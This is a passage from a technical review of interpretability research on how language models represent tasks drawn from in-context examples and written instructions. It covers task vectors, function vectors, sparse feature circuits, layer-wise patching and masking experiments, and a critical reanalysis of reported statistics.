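The heads that Todd and colleagues selected attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "down". In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied what the answer positions contribute in Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features.

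Simply passing a task vector through the autoencoder gave more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead adjusted the feature weights w so that the reconstructed vector still induced the task while using few features:

loss = −log P(correct answers) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

In Gemma 1 2B this removed about 70% of the active features and kept the vector's effect. The remaining features included what they call task-execution features. Almost 90% of their activation fell on the arrows, just before the model has to give an answer. These features are also active in ordinary text. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active at "and", before the second word appears. This matters because an optimiser can find directions that work for the wrong reasons, as the dispute over subspace patching showed.

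Other features, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-detection features, are active at layer 11 instead of 12, with 97% of their activation on the answers in the examples. In the antonym prompt, a detection feature becomes active at "cold", once both halves of the pair are available. Through attention and feedforward layers, it then activates the execution feature at a later arrow, which leads the model to answer "small". When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features and held the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features became much weaker for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and producing the "-ing" form of a verb.

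The account is incomplete. A circuit of 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, preserved only about 60% of the model's performance on average, and disabling a task required removing several hundred nodes. The search also left out the first ten layers, so it can't explain how the model recognises that "hot" and "cold" are opposites.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that each example in a prompt contributes a small task signal, and that the function vector of the whole prompt is approximately a weighted sum of these signals. The weights depend on context, because attention shifts towards examples that identify the task clearly and away from ambiguous ones.

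### Why one vector is often not enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, made by blending the original ones. They derive this for transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Given examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), such a model can in effect estimate a matrix that maps inputs to outputs, here up to a constant:

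W = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

With several examples, W can have a high rank. A task vector holds only the blends Σβᵢxᵢ and Σβᵢyᵢ, from which the model can form

W′ = (Σβᵢyᵢ)(Σβᵢxᵢ)ᵀ

The matrix W′ has rank one, so all of its outputs are multiples of a single vector. Suppose it maps x to y and y back to x. Then both are multiples of that vector, so x = cy for some number c. Applying W′ to both sides gives y = cx = c²y, so c must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

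Task vectors are predicted to fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as switching a letter to the opposite case. In Llama 7B with ten examples, the vector for making letters upper case reached 91% accuracy and the one for lower case 99%. On the combined task, accuracy was 100% with examples but 55% with a vector, because the model produced the right letter but chose its case roughly at random. For switching between singular and plural, accuracy was 76% with examples and 51% with a vector. Antonyms also run in both directions, but their accuracy fell much less, from 83% to 73%, as expected if the model represents opposites as roughly x and −x.

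The experiments support the limit more firmly than the explanation for it. A literal rank-one matrix couldn't map 26 letters to 26 different capitals either, but the one-way vector does this well, so the model must supply much of the mapping itself. The dummy query is also either uppercase or lowercase, so the saved state may simply contain the direction of conversion that was right for that letter. In prompts with a few examples, replacing the states at all the arrows helped a little. With four examples, Llama 13B averaged 81.5% without replacement, 84.7% after replacing the last arrow's state, and 85.6% after replacing the states at all the arrows.

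Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, examined whether models trained from scratch form concentrated task vectors. One task was linear regression, where each prompt has its own hidden weights w and the examples pair an input x with wᵀx. In a three-layer transformer, inserting a state from the second layer gave a squared error of about 0.25, far below the 1.2 of random guessing but above the error when the prompt included examples. In models with four or more layers, no single layer stood out on this task. In eight-layer models, inserting a vector barely improved on guessing, although the models still learned from examples. They suggest that a deeper model can approximate the regression solution directly in one pass, so it relies less on a stored summary of the task.

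Depth can't be the full explanation, because LLaMA models with 32 to 60 layers do yield working vectors. A six-layer model trained on a sine function also kept its task information mainly in the third layer. Yang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised the model's errors when the state from a chosen layer was inserted into a run without examples. With this term, inserted vectors worked nearly as well as examples, unless the chosen layer was among the earliest. A transformer can therefore concentrate the task in one vector, but ordinary training doesn't always produce this result.

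Even where task vectors exist, they may represent only familiar tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) removed the subspace that task vectors occupy from middle-layer activations. This erased more than the whole benefit of context on the main training tasks, but barely changed the loss on tasks outside the training distribution. Removing a different subspace erased much of the benefit on those tasks, while removing a random subspace of the same size erased only about 3%.

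Most of the tasks in this literature are also very simple. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) argue that small benchmarks have limited the analysis, and they assembled 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied negation, which depends on sentence structure. In GPT-J and Qwen3 4B, both kinds of vector worked for finding the negating word in a sentence, with accuracies of about 90% and 80%. For finding the part of the sentence that the word negates, accuracy ranged from 0 to 50%, even though the test included only sentences that the model got right with ten examples. The vectors also did poorly when the model had to give just the last negated word, so long answers are not the only problem. Task vectors did better than function vectors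 here, perhaps because task vectors overwrite a state and so remove earlier results, while function vectors are added to the state and leave those results in place.

### Learning which heads to use

Some of these failures may come from the extraction method. Saglam, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, use gradient descent to learn how much each head should contribute to a single task vector. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, don't sum the heads at all. Their method, SITE, computes each head's average output over 50 prompts of ten examples, then learns for each head how far to move its output towards that average:

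output ← (1 − α) · output + α · average output

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so SITE trains 1,024 values of α for each task, in 400 steps on labelled examples. It changes the heads' outputs only at the last prompt token. The comparison below also includes LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights. The benchmarks are 57 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection; ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another; and two collections of harder questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

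| Method | 57 simple tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.9% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Ten examples | 76.8% | 44.0% | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Function vector | 33.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| Task vector | 59.1% | 33.2% | 31.6% | 42.0% |
| SITE | 90.0% | 47.3% | 38.8% | 58.0% |
| LoRA | 86.8% | 45.8% | 41.0% | 60.4% |

SITE was more accurate than a ten-example prompt on all four benchmarks. On the simple tasks, it led by 10.2 to 14.3 points on average in all 12 models that Park and colleagues tried, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The comparison is uneven, though, because SITE also learns from a labelled training set. Computing the averages from one prompt instead of 50 still gave 89.7% accuracy on the simple tasks, so most of the advantage seems to come from the trained weights. Those weights can themselves hold information about the task,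 so SITE's accuracy doesn't measure only what the demonstrations put into the activations.

On ANLI, which has three possible answers, the task vector's accuracy of 33.2% is no better than guessing, so the vector may have conveyed only the answer format.

Park and colleagues also inserted activations using the heads selected for a different task. Tasks tended to share important heads only when they were similar. Todd and colleagues used a single set of heads for all tasks, which may be one reason function vectors do so poorly in this comparison.

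## At which tokens does the task appear, and does it stay there?

Task vectors usually come from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. A model might represent the task continuously from the first example onwards, or only when it has to answer. To find out which, Li and colleagues probed and patched the format tokens that all their prompts share. Their prompts consist of pairs such as "Q: hot A: cold", with a line break before the "A". Each pair has five format tokens: "Q", the question colon, the line break, "A" and the answer colon. Because these tokens are the same in every task, any difference in their activations between tasks must come from other tokens.

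The main experiments used the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues replicated the findings on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Some of the 14 tasks involve lists, such as picking one word out of five or counting the colours among three words.

### Decodable throughout, transferable before the answer

Linear probes identified the task almost perfectly from nearly every format token once the prompt contained at least one complete example. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may explain some of this accuracy, but accuracy also stayed high when the probes had to distinguish between nine tasks that use the same words, such as reversing a list and picking its first item.

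In the patching test, Li and colleagues copied the state at each format token onto the same token in a prompt without examples, choosing the best layer separately for each token. The state at the answer colon made the models perform most of the tasks. The states at the other four tokens had almost no effect on most tasks, however many examples the prompt contained. One of the few exceptions was picking the first word of a list. The answer in that task starts with the same token as the query, so the model could succeed by repeating the start of the query.

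A transferable representation therefore appears at one answer colon, is missing from the format tokens of the next question, and appears again at the next answer colon. The earlier colon's state remains in the KV cache, where later tokens can still attend to it, but the tokens in between have no state that can set the task by itself.

The contrast between tokens is only partial. When Li and colleagues moved the question colon's state onto the answer colon of a prompt without examples, this partly restored performance on some tasks. Some of the failure at the question colon was therefore due to where the state was inserted, rather than to missing information. Task identity is also represented similarly across tokens. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained only on the other four format tokens recognised all single-answer tasks perfectly at the answer colon, and list operations such as reversal about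 75% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

### More examples make a better vector, with exceptions

Li and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples. Vectors from prompts with more examples restored the task better, and accuracy after patching stayed a roughly constant fraction of the accuracy with the examples in the prompt. The vector at a single colon can therefore condense evidence from the whole prompt. As examples were added in Gemma 3, the vectors for a task tended to become more alike and smaller in norm. In some Qwen3 models they became more varied and larger in norm, so the vectors for a task don't always converge.

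The exceptions in Gemma 3 were two tasks, counting colours and counting fruits. Even with 32 examples, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt, at all three model sizes. The models got better at counting as they saw more examples, so they were using information that the vectors didn't transfer. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that a single vector either doesn't contain or can't restart. That can't be the only obstacle, because in Qwen3 the vectors for translating into French and for picking the first of five words also recovered less than half of the accuracy.

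### How much of a task one vector covers

Some prompts set a different task for each item. Given "upper, Greece, artists", the model has to answer "lower, Athens, artistes", which requires an antonym, a capital and a French translation. A vector taken from the colon before the answer made the models produce the first answer but not the others. When the whole answer followed one rule, as with three antonyms in a row, the vector's effect sometimes lasted past the first answer.

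Li and colleagues then looked for the later subtasks at the commas. They took the state at a comma in the answer to a prompt with examples and copied it to the matching comma in the answer to a prompt without examples. The next word was correct 20 to 46% of the time, depending on the model, but the words after it were almost never correct. Inserting the answer colon's vector at the same comma gave the right word less than 1% of the time. The models evidently set up each subtask shortly before performing it. Because the comma states worked less well than ordinary task vectors, Li and colleagues suspect that the full representation of a later subtask is spread over the colon and the comma.

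A vector can carry parts of two subtasks when a single answer requires both. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B examples such as "fast → Slow", which require the model to find the antonym and capitalise it. They took the average state at the last token and inserted it into prompts for each subtask alone. This recovered 92% of the gap for antonyms and 24% for capitalising. When the task was to take the last item of a list and give its first letter, it recovered 29% for the first step and 101% for the second, so the first step isn't always recovered better. The average over six such tasks was 66%, though choosing the best layer by its test accuracy raises these figures somewhat.

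Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks were simple and that they intervened on only one token and one layer at a time, which could miss a more distributed representation. They repeated the experiments with function vectors, which gave similar results in Qwen3 but failed to restore tasks in Gemma 3.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found a case where patching one token at a time fails to detect the task. They took states from a prompt with examples of one task and inserted them into a prompt with five examples of another. In Llama 3.2 3B, patching the last example token never changed the task at any of the 28 layers, although a probe identified the task there with 100% accuracy. When they instead replaced the states at all the example answers together at layer 8, the model wrote the query in capitals 94% of the time, even though its prompt showed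 words being repeated. Replacing the states at the example inputs had no effect. They didn't test the final colon, so their result doesn't contradict the success of task vectors.

The 94% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer also failed completely between two versions of the capitals task that differed only in a full stop after the answer. Much of the information at these positions may therefore be about the output format. Still, the finding is consistent with the task-detection features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found on the example answers. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) likewise found that higher layers of Gemma 2 2B combine the representations of separate examples to identify the task.

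### Punctuation as a store of context

Colons and commas, the tokens that work best in these experiments, mean little by themselves. Several studies suggest that models use such tokens more generally to collect information about the preceding text. If so, the full stop at the end of a written instruction would be an obvious place to look for the task.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well the preceding text can be rebuilt from one token. They combined the token's states from all layers into a single vector e and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from it. The score of token i is

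Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the preceding tokens, so a low score means good reconstruction. In the OPT, Phi and Llama models they tested, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores, while nouns were among the highest. This shows only that context is easier to decode from "the" than from a noun, at least for a decoder as powerful as a whole language model.

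Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such words from test questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without common function words. When GPT-4o deleted only what it rated as unnecessary to the meaning, accuracy was 40.3%. Deletion also makes the text unnatural, which could itself lower accuracy.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, gave models short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They left the text unchanged and, at each layer, zeroed either the activations at the full stops and question mark or all the others. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation activations were both necessary and sufficient for a correct answer. The same was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

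In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough, possibly because the prompt ended there, as it does in the example. The model makes its prediction at the last token, so the information has to reach that token whether or not punctuation has a special role.

Swapping the full stops gives better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with one from another prompt, then asked about a fact that only the other prompt contained. In DeepSeek, answers matched the other prompt about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was small in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the states at the sentence's words had lost much of its effect by that layer, which suggests that the information had moved to the full stop. *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation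 Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) had already reported that GPT-2 gathers facts and rules at full stops. In both studies, however, the models had extra training on these puzzles, whose short sentences all end in punctuation. Even then the models differed, so one can't assume that full stops collect the context in an ordinary chat model.

### Why heavy attention does not show storage

The tokens that receive the most attention are not necessarily the ones that store task information. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content are called attention sinks, and the first token of the text is usually one. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) cite a 2019 study of the language model BERT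 in which some heads attended almost exclusively to separators, full stops and commas. They describe this as a kind of "no-op", because what the head reads from those tokens barely changes the state.

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to "capital", whose value vector has length 5. The comma then contributes a vector of length 0.09, while "capital" contributes one more than five times as long (0.5) with a ninth of the attention. The first token is an even clearer case, because its state can't contain anything about the rest of the prompt, however much attention it attracts.

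Chauhan and colleagues cite work suggesting that sinks keep the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar in long texts. Setting a sink to zero could therefore ruin the answer even if the token stored no content, which is another reason to trust the swaps more than the removals.

Tokens can also matter by directing attention to other tokens. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to repeat a name from the prompt. They stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but let the last token attend to it directly. In two of five prompt templates, the model often gave a wrong name or none, and the last token's attention to the name dropped sharply. Manually restoring that attention corrected almost all the answers. The surrounding words had helped the model find the name, and further tests indicated that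 they seldom stored it.

### How many layers need the examples

Task information also develops from layer to layer. Sia and colleagues tested when a model stops needing the examples in its prompt by hiding them from all later tokens from a chosen layer upwards, and varying that layer. Llama 3.1 8B translated English into French nearly as well as usual when the mask began at about layer 14 of 32, but it could barely translate when the mask began a few layers lower. GPT-Neo 2.7B needed the examples until about layer 25 of 32, and BLOOM 3B until layer 15 to 20 of 30. In those two models, the number of examples had little effect on the layer at which they were no longer needed.

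For Llama, the turning point lies in the middle layers, where inserted task vectors also tend to work best. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) similarly found that task-vector accuracy rises through a first stage of layers, in which the model extracts the task from the examples. But the masking result doesn't mean that the model reads the examples once and then carries the task along. The lower layers stay unmasked, so each new word of the translation can read the examples again. With five examples, skipping them from layer 14 onwards would save roughly

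(32 − 14)/32 × 5/6 ≈ 47%

of the processing, and the rest of the computation would still need them.

The model may need other parts of the prompt for longer. When Sia and colleagues masked the sentence to be translated, performance recovered at later layers and more gradually. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, He and colleagues let the model read a name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. The model never produced the name with windows in the first half of the network, and did with some in the second half. However, *METER* (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions about a text, and blocking attention from the answer options to the evidence after layer 24 did not affect accuracy. Information from the evidence had evidently reached the options by then, whereas the model apparently has to fetch an exact name later.

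Masking also separates the steps of a two-step task. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, one task was to give a word's antonym and capitalize it. Hiding the examples from an intermediate layer onwards could make the model answer "fast" with "slow", but when the mask started a few layers later, it answered "Slow". This pattern recurred across 15 tasks and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, although the tasks combined clearly different steps, which makes the order easier to see. The same study masked written constraints in 69 longer prompts for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Compliance with format requirements, such as answering in JSON, rose sharply when the mask began between layers 17 and 20, while compliance with tone and content requirements rose more gradually.

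### From layout to rule

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) followed a similar development on harder tasks. They generated 1,600 puzzles in which a model sees three pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A rule might recolour the objects inside a frame or move objects to an edge. They recorded the model's state at the closing bracket of the third example and averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle.

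They then measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer in activation space than two with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the early layers of Qwen3.5 27B, puzzles grouped mainly by the layout of their grids. Grouping by action, such as recolouring or moving, rose from 61.6% at layer 0 to 73.4% at layer 39, where grouping by layout was 62.5%. Puzzles with the same action might group together because they look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison among visually similar puzzles. The peak for action fell only to 71.6%.

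The states at the bracket therefore come to reflect how the examples transform the grids more than how the grids look. Mondorf and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't change the states and observe the effect on the answers. The model also didn't solve the puzzles consistently despite this grouping. It solved at least one of ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. The bracket also comes before the query, at a stage where Li and colleagues could usually decode the task but not transfer it.

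## How is a written instruction represented, and does it match the representation from examples?

A written instruction states the task explicitly and usually ends before the query begins. The model could therefore build a summary of the task at the instruction's last token, typically a full stop or colon. Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for such a summary in the activations at that token, which they call "instruction vectors".

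### Moving an instruction onto an empty token

The experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which are available at several stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it further on pairs of better and worse responses.

In two pairs of tasks, both tasks use the same queries. Given an adjective, the model states either its antonym or its comparative form. Given an animal, it states either its typical colour or whether it can fly. Four harder tasks come from the benchmark BIG-Bench: checking the interpretation of a metaphor, deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no, counting objects, and picking which of two statements is sarcastic. Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the state at the last instruction token onto a filler token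 before the query, at one layer or two layers at once, and measured how much the reciprocal rank of the right answer rose.

The gains were largest at a few layers. In the 1B base model, patching layers 4 and 8 raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17 on average for the flying task, and patching layer 1 alone raised it by 0.14 for antonyms. In the 7B SFT model, combinations of layers 5 to 9 were among the best for comparatives, with gains of up to 0.13. Patching had little effect on the four harder tasks. In the 1B SFT model, no layer or pair of layers raised the reciprocal rank by 0.01 or more on any of them, and in the 7B models only the sarcasm task gained more than 0.05.

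A gain of 0.17 would result if the right answer moved from far down the list to first place in one case out of six, or to sixth place in every case. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the last token stores sufficient information about the instruction, but gains of this size support only the weaker claim that it stores some useful information. They also didn't patch in a random vector or the state from a different instruction for comparison. The flying instruction ends with "Print 'yes' or 'no'", so part of its gain could come from the answer format. They never removed the last token's state from a normal run, so the patching doesn't show that the model relies on this token when it can also read the rest of the instruction.

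### Do two layers achieve more than the sum of their effects?

The most striking claim concerns pairs of layers. If f(i) is the effect of patching layer i, Bigoulaeva and colleagues call instruction vectors superadditive because

f(i and j) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

They infer that the states at different layers interact nonlinearly. Their detailed results support the inequality for some pairs and contradict it for others:

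| Model and task | Measure | One layer alone | Other layer alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, flying | Reciprocal rank | Layer 4: at most 0.05 | Layer 8: at most 0.05 | About 0.10 at most | 0.17 |
| 1B base, colour | Reciprocal rank | Layer 6: 0.11 | Layer 7: 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 1B DPO, antonym | Reciprocal rank | Layer 0: 0.10 | Layer 3: 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 7B DPO, flying | Logit | Layer 0: 4.05 | Layer 1: 3.44 | 7.49 | 4.41 |
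| 7B base, antonym | Logit | Layer 5: −6.54 | Layer 7: −6.58 | −13.12 | −6.51 |

Patching two layers together sometimes helped more than patching either one alone, as it clearly did on the flying task in the 1B base model. But in the 1B DPO model, patching layers 0 and 3 together helped less with antonyms than patching either one alone.

To test the inequality, Bigoulaeva and colleagues took the ten best combinations for each task, marked the inequality as true or false for every sample, and ran a t-test. They report that it holds significantly for all models and tasks. But the t-statistics are all around −1,000 or lower, which is what comparing the share of true samples with 50 instead of 0.5 would produce. That error would make the result significant regardless of the data.

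The shares can still be calculated from the statistics, assuming 100 samples. For layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, a pair the paper singles out, the inequality held in only 39% of samples in the 1B SFT model. It held in 57% for layers 4 and 8 in the base model, and in 84% for layers 3 and 13 on the colour task in the SFT model. Some pairs also pass trivially, because the inequality allows equality. For antonyms in the SFT model, layer 3 alone gained 0.14, and adding the last layer left the gain at 0.14.

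When two layers have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, the output measure may be the reason. Two equal additions to the logit can each raise the reciprocal rank only slightly but raise it a lot together.

The joint effect could also exceed the sum because of how a patch reaches the query. The query tokens can attend to the filler token at every layer. If only layer 8 is patched, the keys and values at lower layers still come from a filler without any instruction. A patch at layer 4 reaches the query earlier, but after that layer the filler token can't gather more from the instruction, whereas the original full stop could. Patching both layers supplies an early version of the state and an updated one. If the model needs the early version to prepare the query and the later one to choose the answer, the joint effect will exceed the sum. That would be a real nonlinear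 interaction, but any computation with two dependent steps could produce it, so it wouldn't be specific to instructions.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report logits, which avoid the distortion from ranks, but these are inconclusive. In the 7B DPO model, layers 0 and 1 together raised the logit for the flying task by much less than the sum of their separate effects. In the base models, all the effects on antonyms and comparatives were negative, even for the best combinations. Negative effects can satisfy the inequality even when neither patch helps the other. In the last row of the table, each patch lowers the logit by about 6.5, and both together lower it by the same amount. The inequality holds because the combined effect, −6.51, is greater than the sum of the separate effects, −13.12.

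The colour task in the 1B base model is one case where combining layers had a superadditive effect on the logit. Patching layer 6 alone raised the logit by 0.55, patching layer 14 alone raised it by at most 0.37, and patching both raised it by 1.15. But patching layer 6 and the last layer together raised it by 1.08, even though the query can read a patch made that late at most once, so the cause of the increase is unclear. Some layers clearly interact, but the evidence doesn't establish that instruction vectors are superadditive in general.

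### Paraphrases and the paths to the answer

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested whether the states depend on the exact wording of the instruction. They generated 200 paraphrases of each instruction and trained a linear probe on some of the resulting states. The probe identified the task from the remaining states with more than 98% accuracy in both the base and the instruction-tuned models, so the states of different tasks are separable even without instruction tuning. Part of the accuracy could come from recognising words, since the paraphrases of one instruction probably share vocabulary, such as "opposite" for antonyms. The study doesn't include a comparison with a classifier trained on the text alone.

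To find out what later layers do with the state, they traced paths through the 1B models instead of patching. For any particular input, one can replace the nonlinear parts of the network with matrices that give the same result. In a feedforward layer whose units are either on or off, this gives

output = W₂ D W₁ x

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. With D fixed, the whole network becomes a sum of linear paths, each leading from one input token through a series of heads and feedforward layers to the answer. The number of paths is enormous, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed each head only to the token it attended to most. They kept the paths that by themselves ranked the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

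For most tasks, more of these paths started at the last instruction token than at any other token they examined. The exception was the flying instruction: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly ..." There, the most paths started at the first full stop, where the task has been fully described and only the output format is missing. When they followed more than one token per head, the most common starting point for antonyms was the token just before the full stop. The useful state therefore seems to form where the task description becomes complete, which can be before the end of the instruction.

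They then compared the heads on the paths from the last instruction token for the antonym and comparative tasks. The table gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in either. The first figure in each cell comes from following one token per head, and the second from following two.

| 1B checkpoint | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
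|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
| SFT | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.83 |

The two tasks use nearly the same heads in the early layers, but their heads overlap less in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues interpret this as circuit selection, in which shared heads in the early layers build the instruction vector, and the vector then determines which heads process the query. They add that a base model can build the vector but needs instruction tuning to select circuits.

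The table doesn't support that last point. In layers 6 to 9, the tuned models separate the two tasks more than the base model does. But in layers 10 to 15, the base model separates them more than either tuned model when the analysis follows two tokens per head. The path analysis also involves no intervention, so it shows only that different instructions are associated with different later heads. A direct test would replace the antonym state with the comparative state and check whether the later heads change accordingly.

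### Formed at the full stop, assembled before the answer

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that models process instructions before the query arrives. Li and colleagues found that a state able to set the task by itself appears mainly at the colon before the answer. Both findings can hold, though they seem contradictory, because the experiments differ enough.

Li and colleagues used demonstrations, which never state the task. Their successful patches were applied at the answer colon, after the query, where the state feeds directly into the prediction. In the instruction experiments, the patched token comes before the query, so its information must reach later tokens through attention. Li and colleagues also measured success by counting correct answers, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted any rise in the correct answer's rank. A patch that moved the correct answer from rank 1,000 to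 rank 6 would have no effect on accuracy but would raise the reciprocal rank by about 0.17, as much as the best pair of layers did on the flying task.

Both could also describe the same process. A model might store partial information about the task at the full stop, then combine it with other parts of the prompt at the answer colon, where a single state is enough to set the task. This could be tested by patching both positions in the same instruction prompts and scoring both by accuracy.

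Eager processing also depends on the layout of the prompt. In these experiments, the instruction always came before the query and was clearly separated from it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are often not laid out this way. In "Is it true that penguins can fly?", for example, the animal appears before the instruction is complete.

### Function vectors from instructions

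Davidson and colleagues compared function vectors extracted from instructions with those extracted from demonstrations, using the same 50 simple tasks in 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. Some are explicit, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and others are vague, such as "Identify the administrative center". For each task and model, they extracted the instruction vector from the five instructions that worked best.

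In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 7.7% of bare queries correctly and 85.1% with one of the five instructions, so an accuracy of 50% would recover about 55% of that gap. The vectors worked much better in models that had post-training, such as SFT and DPO, than in base models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they worked poorly at the standard depth, a third of the way up the model, but better at a higher layer.

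Demonstration vectors reached higher accuracies than instruction vectors, but Davidson and colleagues tested demonstration vectors mainly on prompts with shuffled examples, which is an easier setting. Both kinds of vector did worse in the other's setting, and instruction vectors lost more accuracy.

### Mostly different heads

For each kind of prompt, Davidson and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest average effect on the right answer. The two lists shared seven heads in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. They are therefore mostly different, but far from independent: two random lists of 20 from the 672 heads of the 3B model would share only

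20 × 20 / 672 ≈ 0.6

heads on average. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were also more alike.

The effect of instructions is spread over more heads than the effect of demonstrations. In these Llama models, the top 20 heads for demonstrations had average scores 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as the top 20 for instructions, and the ratio was smaller for the top 100. A list of 20 heads therefore captures less of the mechanism for instructions. If many heads have similar small scores, chance also has more influence on which ones rank in the top 20, so the overlap between the two lists may understate how much the mechanisms share.

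Davidson and colleagues then built one vector using heads chosen with instructions and activations from demonstrations, and another using the reverse. Both did worse than vectors whose heads and activations came from the same method, but performance usually fell less with the heads chosen with instructions, except in base models tested with shuffled examples. They conclude that following instructions relies on heads that also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, whereas the main heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. Vectors built from the least important heads did no better than adding nothing, so the result doesn't hold for just any set of heads.

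The scores of the individual heads are more ambiguous. In absolute terms, they show the same asymmetry. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, the heads chosen with instructions scored 0.0037 on demonstrations, and those chosen with demonstrations scored 0.0019 on instructions. But the top scores are much higher for demonstrations, and the asymmetry reverses when scores are measured relative to the heads chosen for each setting. The demonstration heads reached 28 to 50% of the instruction heads' score on instructions, while the instruction heads reached only 16 to 25% of the demonstration heads' score on demonstrations. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is therefore better evidence for the original asymmetry.

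Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, although adding the same vector twice sometimes helped as much as adding both. Davidson and colleagues found that doubling a vector helped as much less often when they tested it outside its own setting, and that the effect was weaker when they used the best layers instead of a fixed depth. This suggests that the two vectors contain partly different information, which would help explain why prompts that combine an instruction with examples work well.

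### What post-training changes

An instruction vector extracted from a post-trained model can also work in the corresponding base model. In three of the base models that Davidson and colleagues tested, the transferred vector raised accuracy almost to the level it reached in the post-trained version. In the Llama 3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Where transfer works, the base model can evidently use a stronger instruction vector than those extracted from the base model itself.

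In the OLMo 2 7B models, instruction vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, while the last stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. Given written instructions, the base model already reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the final model. Post-training therefore made the task easier to extract as a vector without making the model much better at these tasks. This also suggests that models can use instructions without tuning, at least when the instructions are this simple.

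### Heads whose outputs name the task

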